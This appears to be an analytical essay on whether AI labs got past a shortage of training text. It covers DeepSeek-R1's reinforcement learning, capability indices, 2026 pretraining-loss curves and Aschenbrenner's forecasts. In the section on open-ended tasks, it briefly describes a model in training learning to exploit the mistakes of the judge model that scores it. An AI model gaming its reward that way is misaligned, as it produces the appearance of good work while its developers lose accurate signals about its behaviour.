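In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* reported the first detailed public test of the bet. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3. It then trained the model by RL alone, using problems with checkable answers, and called the result R1-Zero. The score depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was in the required format.

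On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers, accuracy reached 86.7%. The solutions grew longer as training went on, and the model began to revisit its earlier steps. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

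To make R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then applied RL. It had this model write many solutions and kept about 600,000 good ones. It then added 200,000 examples of other tasks, trained on the whole set, and finished with another round of RL. The table compares R1 with the ordinary chat version of DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same base model.

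| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% |

The gains were largest on tests that resembled the training problems. Factual recall hardly improved, as one would expect from a method that trains the model to solve problems but gives it little new information.

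DeepSeek also tested synthetic data directly by training a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples. This model scored 72.6% on the AIME. The same small model scored only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with RL alone. It therefore improved more from training on text that a stronger model had written and DeepSeek had filtered than from RL.

Of Aschenbrenner's three candidates, RL and checked synthetic data worked, but self-play did less well. DeepSeek tried a search method modelled on AlphaGo's and abandoned it because a text can continue in far more ways than a board game, and the researchers could not train a model to evaluate partial solutions reliably.

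### Equal loss, unequal ability

A comparison of OpenAI's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) suggests that RL had a large effect at the frontier too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models. That loss does not reflect RL, which comes after pretraining.

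The figures come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between about 0.902 and 0.904, but their capability scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's version gives o3 a similar score, 147. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than all three, about 0.876, but scores only 137. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, while their scores rise from 130 to 133 and then 140.

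Epoch AI found that the best models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year. At that rate, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken more than three and a half years, but OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that performance rose with the amount of computation used for RL, as it had in pretraining, and that it had used ten times as much for o3 as before.

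The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of RL. OpenAI probably also trained its reasoning models on selected high-quality data, and o3 uses far more computation per answer than GPT-4o. But a model benefits little from the extra computation unless it has learned to use it, so it is fair to credit much of the gain to the new training.

Other companies' models show a similar pattern. In a November 2026 analysis, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models whose base models predicted text equally well, capability scores still rose about half as fast (95% interval: 35% to 75%) as at the open frontier as a whole. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure holds for the leading private models.

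### Tasks without an answer key

All these measurements share a weakness. The benchmarks in a capability index consist mostly of tasks whose answers a computer can mark, and those are the tasks on which laboratories can most easily use RL. A model could gain 22 points while improving much less at planning a research programme or judging a business strategy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

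Mills's objection still applies to open-ended tasks. These have no correct answer to check against, so a laboratory has to use human judges, which is slow, or train a second model to predict what people would prefer. The model in training can then learn to exploit the second model's mistakes. DeepSeek left such judge models out of R1-Zero's training for this reason. It did use one for the final version of R1, which scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended replies, against 70.0% for the chat version of DeepSeek-V3. That suggests some of the benefit carries over to open-ended tasks, but an AI model grades that test.

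Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, notes that models struggled with high-school mathematics competitions in 2024 and that in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. But he also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new areas of mathematics.

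Patel thinks this matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, but a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and it can measure that. If he is right, the gap is a smaller problem for Aschenbrenner than for most forecasters, because Aschenbrenner defines AGI as a system that can do an AI researcher's job. But part of that job is deciding which questions deserve a large, expensive experiment, and the result may take weeks to arrive. RL works best when a model can make thousands of attempts and get quick feedback on each.

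### One method, two places in the forecast

The bet is hard to score because Aschenbrenner lists RL twice, once as a way past the data wall and once as a form of unhobbling. DeepSeek-R1 looks more like unhobbling. DeepSeek later said the additional training cost about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for the base model, and the method could only strengthen solutions the model could already find occasionally. OpenAI's experience with o3 fits better as a way past the data wall, since a lab that keeps getting better results from more RL has found a new use for its growing computing power.

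How much of the forecast the evidence supports depends on what the bet was. If the bet was that models would keep becoming more capable despite the shortage of text, it succeeded through RL, at least for tasks with checkable answers. If it was that the new methods would produce better base models, the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 doesn't support Aschenbrenner, because the loss stayed the same. He also can't count the same gain twice, as the solution that keeps his 5 OOMs of effective compute useful and as the unhobbling that comes on top of them.

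## Whether base models stalled, and what that did to the forecast

Aschenbrenner warned that if the labs found no way around the shortage of text, "we'd plateau". Outsiders could not check this properly until late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of their models. OpenAI's figures show something close to a plateau from 2023 to the end of 2025. But a shortage of text probably did not cause it, and OpenAI's models kept getting more capable throughout.

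### Doubts in 2024

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the prediction of AGI by 2027 rested on several leaps of faith, including the assumption that data would not hold models back. He cited the estimate that good public text would last until about 2028 and gave reasons it might run short sooner. The New York Times and Getty Images were suing AI companies over copyright, and if they won, the companies could lose text they already used. Machine-written text was also filling the web with errors that later models would learn.

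His most interesting objection was that experts never write down much of what they know. An AI researcher may have a good sense of which experiment is worth running without having recorded why. A model meant to do this researcher's job would then lack some of the most useful material, however much of the web it was trained on.

Kannegieter thought Aschenbrenner's answers to the data shortage were "just faith that researchers will find a solution". He asked how anyone could tell whether synthetic data resembled the real world without real data to compare it with. He thought the problem made the 2027 forecast too early, but not that it was permanent. He was right that Aschenbrenner's essay contained no method, but OpenAI released its first reasoning models about six weeks after his critique. His point about unwritten expertise has held up better, because RL makes up for missing text mainly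 where a computer can check the result.

In November 2024, base models seemed to have plateaued. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and Bloomberg also reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic. In December, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told a research conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because "we have but one internet". OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

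### Checking the OOMs after a year

In June 2025 Nathan Delisle audited the forecast using public figures. For physical compute, he drew a line that started at GPT-4's training run (about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) and rose by half an OOM a year, then compared newer models with it. For the other two drivers, he collected published gains and converted them into OOMs a year.

| Driver | Delisle's estimate |
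|---|---|
| Physical compute | models between 0.76 OOM below the line and about 0.4 above it |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.2 to 0.8 OOM a year, midpoint about 0.55 |
| Unhobbling | 0.2 to 0.9 OOM a year, midpoint about 0.56 |

Delisle concluded that the evidence roughly supported Aschenbrenner's pace, but each estimate has problems. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was above the compute line, while GPT-4.5 and Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth were below it. Several of the figures were speculative, and he had none for OpenAI's reasoning models or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He suggested that Behemoth would come closer to the line if the estimate included computation that the usual formula leaves out. But the same correction would also raise GPT-4's figure, and with it the line.

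Delisle's estimate of algorithmic progress appears to contain an error. He multiplied the savings from better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters), designs that use only some of the parameters for each token, and better-chosen data, for a total of between 3.5 and 10 times. He spread this over "the 15 months since GPT-4", but GPT-4 had been out for 27 months. Over 27 months, the same savings come to about 0.24 to 0.44 OOM a year, less than Aschenbrenner's 0.5. Large training runs may also fall short of the published savings, since laboratories adopt few of the optimisers reported to produce them.

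The figure for unhobbling is the weakest. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score in competition mathematics rose 4.5-fold, and Delisle counted this as a 4.5-fold increase in compute. The two are not equivalent, and Delisle himself called the conversion a heuristic.

Delisle's audit could not have detected the data wall, because it measured only whether the inputs were growing. He excluded the question of whether models would improve in proportion.

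Later work suggests that algorithmic progress itself depends on data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Newer datasets let a model reach the same test results with 12 times less computation, and newer recipes with 3.7 times less. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the computation needed by about 44 times, or 0.27 OOM a year. About two-thirds of that gain, counted in OOMs, came from collecting and selecting better text. If these proportions held at the frontier, a shortage of good text would slow gains in algorithmic efficiency as well as weaken the effect of bigger computers.

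These results may not hold at the scale of Llama 3, which used about four million times as much computation as the largest of these models. Patel and Han think that bigger models need less careful selection, and that better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible. They had no particular reason to think the laboratories were running out of useful data, but they had not tested whether synthetic data could replace it.

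### What the loss curves show

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, of 13 OpenAI base models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.78 means about 46%.

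*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell by roughly 0.07 in the first three years or so and by 0.12 in the next nine months. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR puts it between four and ten, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). Even a ratio of four is surprising, because under standard scaling laws each further OOM of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

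Raschka takes the curve as proof that pretraining has not plateaued. That is true of the whole series, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little improvement in the middle. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4, but its base model predicted text only slightly better than GPT-4's. The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

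GPT-4.5 is the exception in the flat stretch. Its loss was about 0.027 lower than GPT-4o's, more than a year's progress at OpenAI's rate in that period. So the model that prompted the gloomy reports of 2024 had improved at prediction, as expected of a larger model. People were disappointed that this improvement did so little to make it more useful, and it soon looked worse next to o3.

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measured loss on different text, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their levels.

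### Why OpenAI's loss stopped falling and then fell fast

The Anthropic curve is the best evidence that lack of text was not OpenAI's main problem. Both companies had access to much the same public web, and if new text had run out in 2023 or 2024, Anthropic's progress should have stalled too. This is not conclusive, since Anthropic may have started with less text or made better use of synthetic data. But GPT-4.5 is further evidence, because OpenAI still got a lower loss in early 2025 when it trained a bigger model.

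On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, which gw describes as common knowledge in the industry, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its computing power kept growing. OpenAI then solved its pretraining problems and applied the accumulated gains together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to the break in METR's fit. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left enough time for another, larger run.

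This account makes the sevenfold acceleration less dramatic. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-3.5, OpenAI's loss fell by a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the rate of the flat years. The account can also be tested, because a company can use up a backlog of gains only once. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate through 2027, the backlog will no longer be enough to explain it. gw does not claim to know that the account is true, only that it should be the default until another explanation does better.

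One of those other explanations is that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. That forecast does not establish that AI caused the change in February 2026.

OpenAI may also have found a way to make large amounts of useful synthetic text. Patel and Han write that the labs obviously use synthetic data widely. If that was the cause, Aschenbrenner's prediction came true in the base models, which the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 could not show. OpenAI has not revealed what its models trained on, so the cause cannot be determined from the loss curve. Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would show whether OpenAI was getting more from each FLOP or using more FLOPs.

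The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, and a real improvement could look like a flat line. The test sample is also small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

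Ord has also objected that OpenAI tested its models only on code. Companies now train their models on more code, so a model could get better at predicting code without getting better at anything else. Ivanov checked this on 19 open-weight reasoning models by measuring their base models' loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material. The three measures were strongly correlated, and his results hardly depended on which one he used. This weakens the objection, but OpenAI may have changed its training mix more than the developers of those models did.

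### Capability during the flat years

While OpenAI's base models were hardly improving, its finished models were improving faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures around the time that reasoning models arrived. Labs increased their use of RL and let models reason at length before answering at about the same time, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on such conditions, which would mean that the acceleration was real but uneven.

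The speed-up happened at different times at different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at each laboratory's best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, but Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Many people attribute the late-2025 speed-up to AI agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic started large-scale RL training of reasoning models later than OpenAI did.

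This makes it hard to infer capability from pretraining loss. OpenAI's models improved fastest relative to their past when the loss was flat, and when the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a matching jump. Techkoll reports a possible explanation from the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. A model can do better on a benchmark by predicting each token better, or by making better use of a long series of tokens, as a reasoning model does when it works through a problem. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and more from prediction in 2026, benchmark scores could have risen steadily throughout. The researchers published this as a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

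During the flat years, base models did not improve with effective compute as Aschenbrenner had expected, but overall progress did not slow. At OpenAI, almost all the progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from unhobbling, which he had left off the effective compute scale. A forecaster who counted only OOMs of effective compute would have predicted roughly the right pace but misidentified its cause.

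### Whether the laboratories drifted apart

Aschenbrenner also expected secret solutions to the data shortage to create gaps between laboratories and leave open-source developers behind. In a June 2024 review of the essays, the blogger Peter McCluskey called this part "a bit suspicious". He thought the companies had used only the easiest text and that plenty more existed for those willing to pay for it. He expected companies to differ modestly in how quickly they spent the money, and the most advanced to run short of compute before data. He was reluctant to name the untapped sources in case some companies had not thought of them, so his claim is hard to check.

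The leading laboratories did diverge for a while. OpenAI's early start with reasoning models put it ahead of the others in late 2024, and Anthropic needed about a year to achieve a similar speed-up. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic is now improving faster than OpenAI. But DeepSeek published a detailed version of the method only four months after OpenAI released o1-preview.

Open models have also stayed closer to the leading private models than Aschenbrenner expected. In mid-2026 the best open models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, were perhaps three to six months behind and much cheaper to use. One reason may be distillation, in which developers train on a stronger model's answers and acquire some of its abilities without knowing how its makers produced them. Several Chinese developers face credible accusations of doing this. Distillation is a use of synthetic data, so one of the methods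 Aschenbrenner hoped would get past the data wall also makes a lead harder to protect.

The gap between open models and the frontier may be growing slowly, which fits Aschenbrenner's remark that open models would find it harder to keep up. Ivanov estimates that the best open reasoning models gain 13.3 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 16.6 for the frontier as a whole. At those rates, open models fall behind by about another two and a half months each year. But a gap of months is much smaller than the advantage Aschenbrenner had in mind when he wrote of China being stuck at the data wall.

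### The November 2026 letter

In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would arrive before the end of the decade. According to Dina's account of his November 2026 letter to investors, he now forecasts "full-on superintelligence in 2028". The new date implies that data will be at most a brief obstacle, because a laboratory that ran short of useful training data in 2027 would have to find a remedy within months.

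The letter's readers were investors in his fund, which had lost 67% of its value in July, as Sen and Saini reported for Reuters. Mills's objection to the laboratories' confidence in 2024 applies here too, since a fund manager trying to keep investors after such a loss has good reason to sound sure of the future he is betting on.
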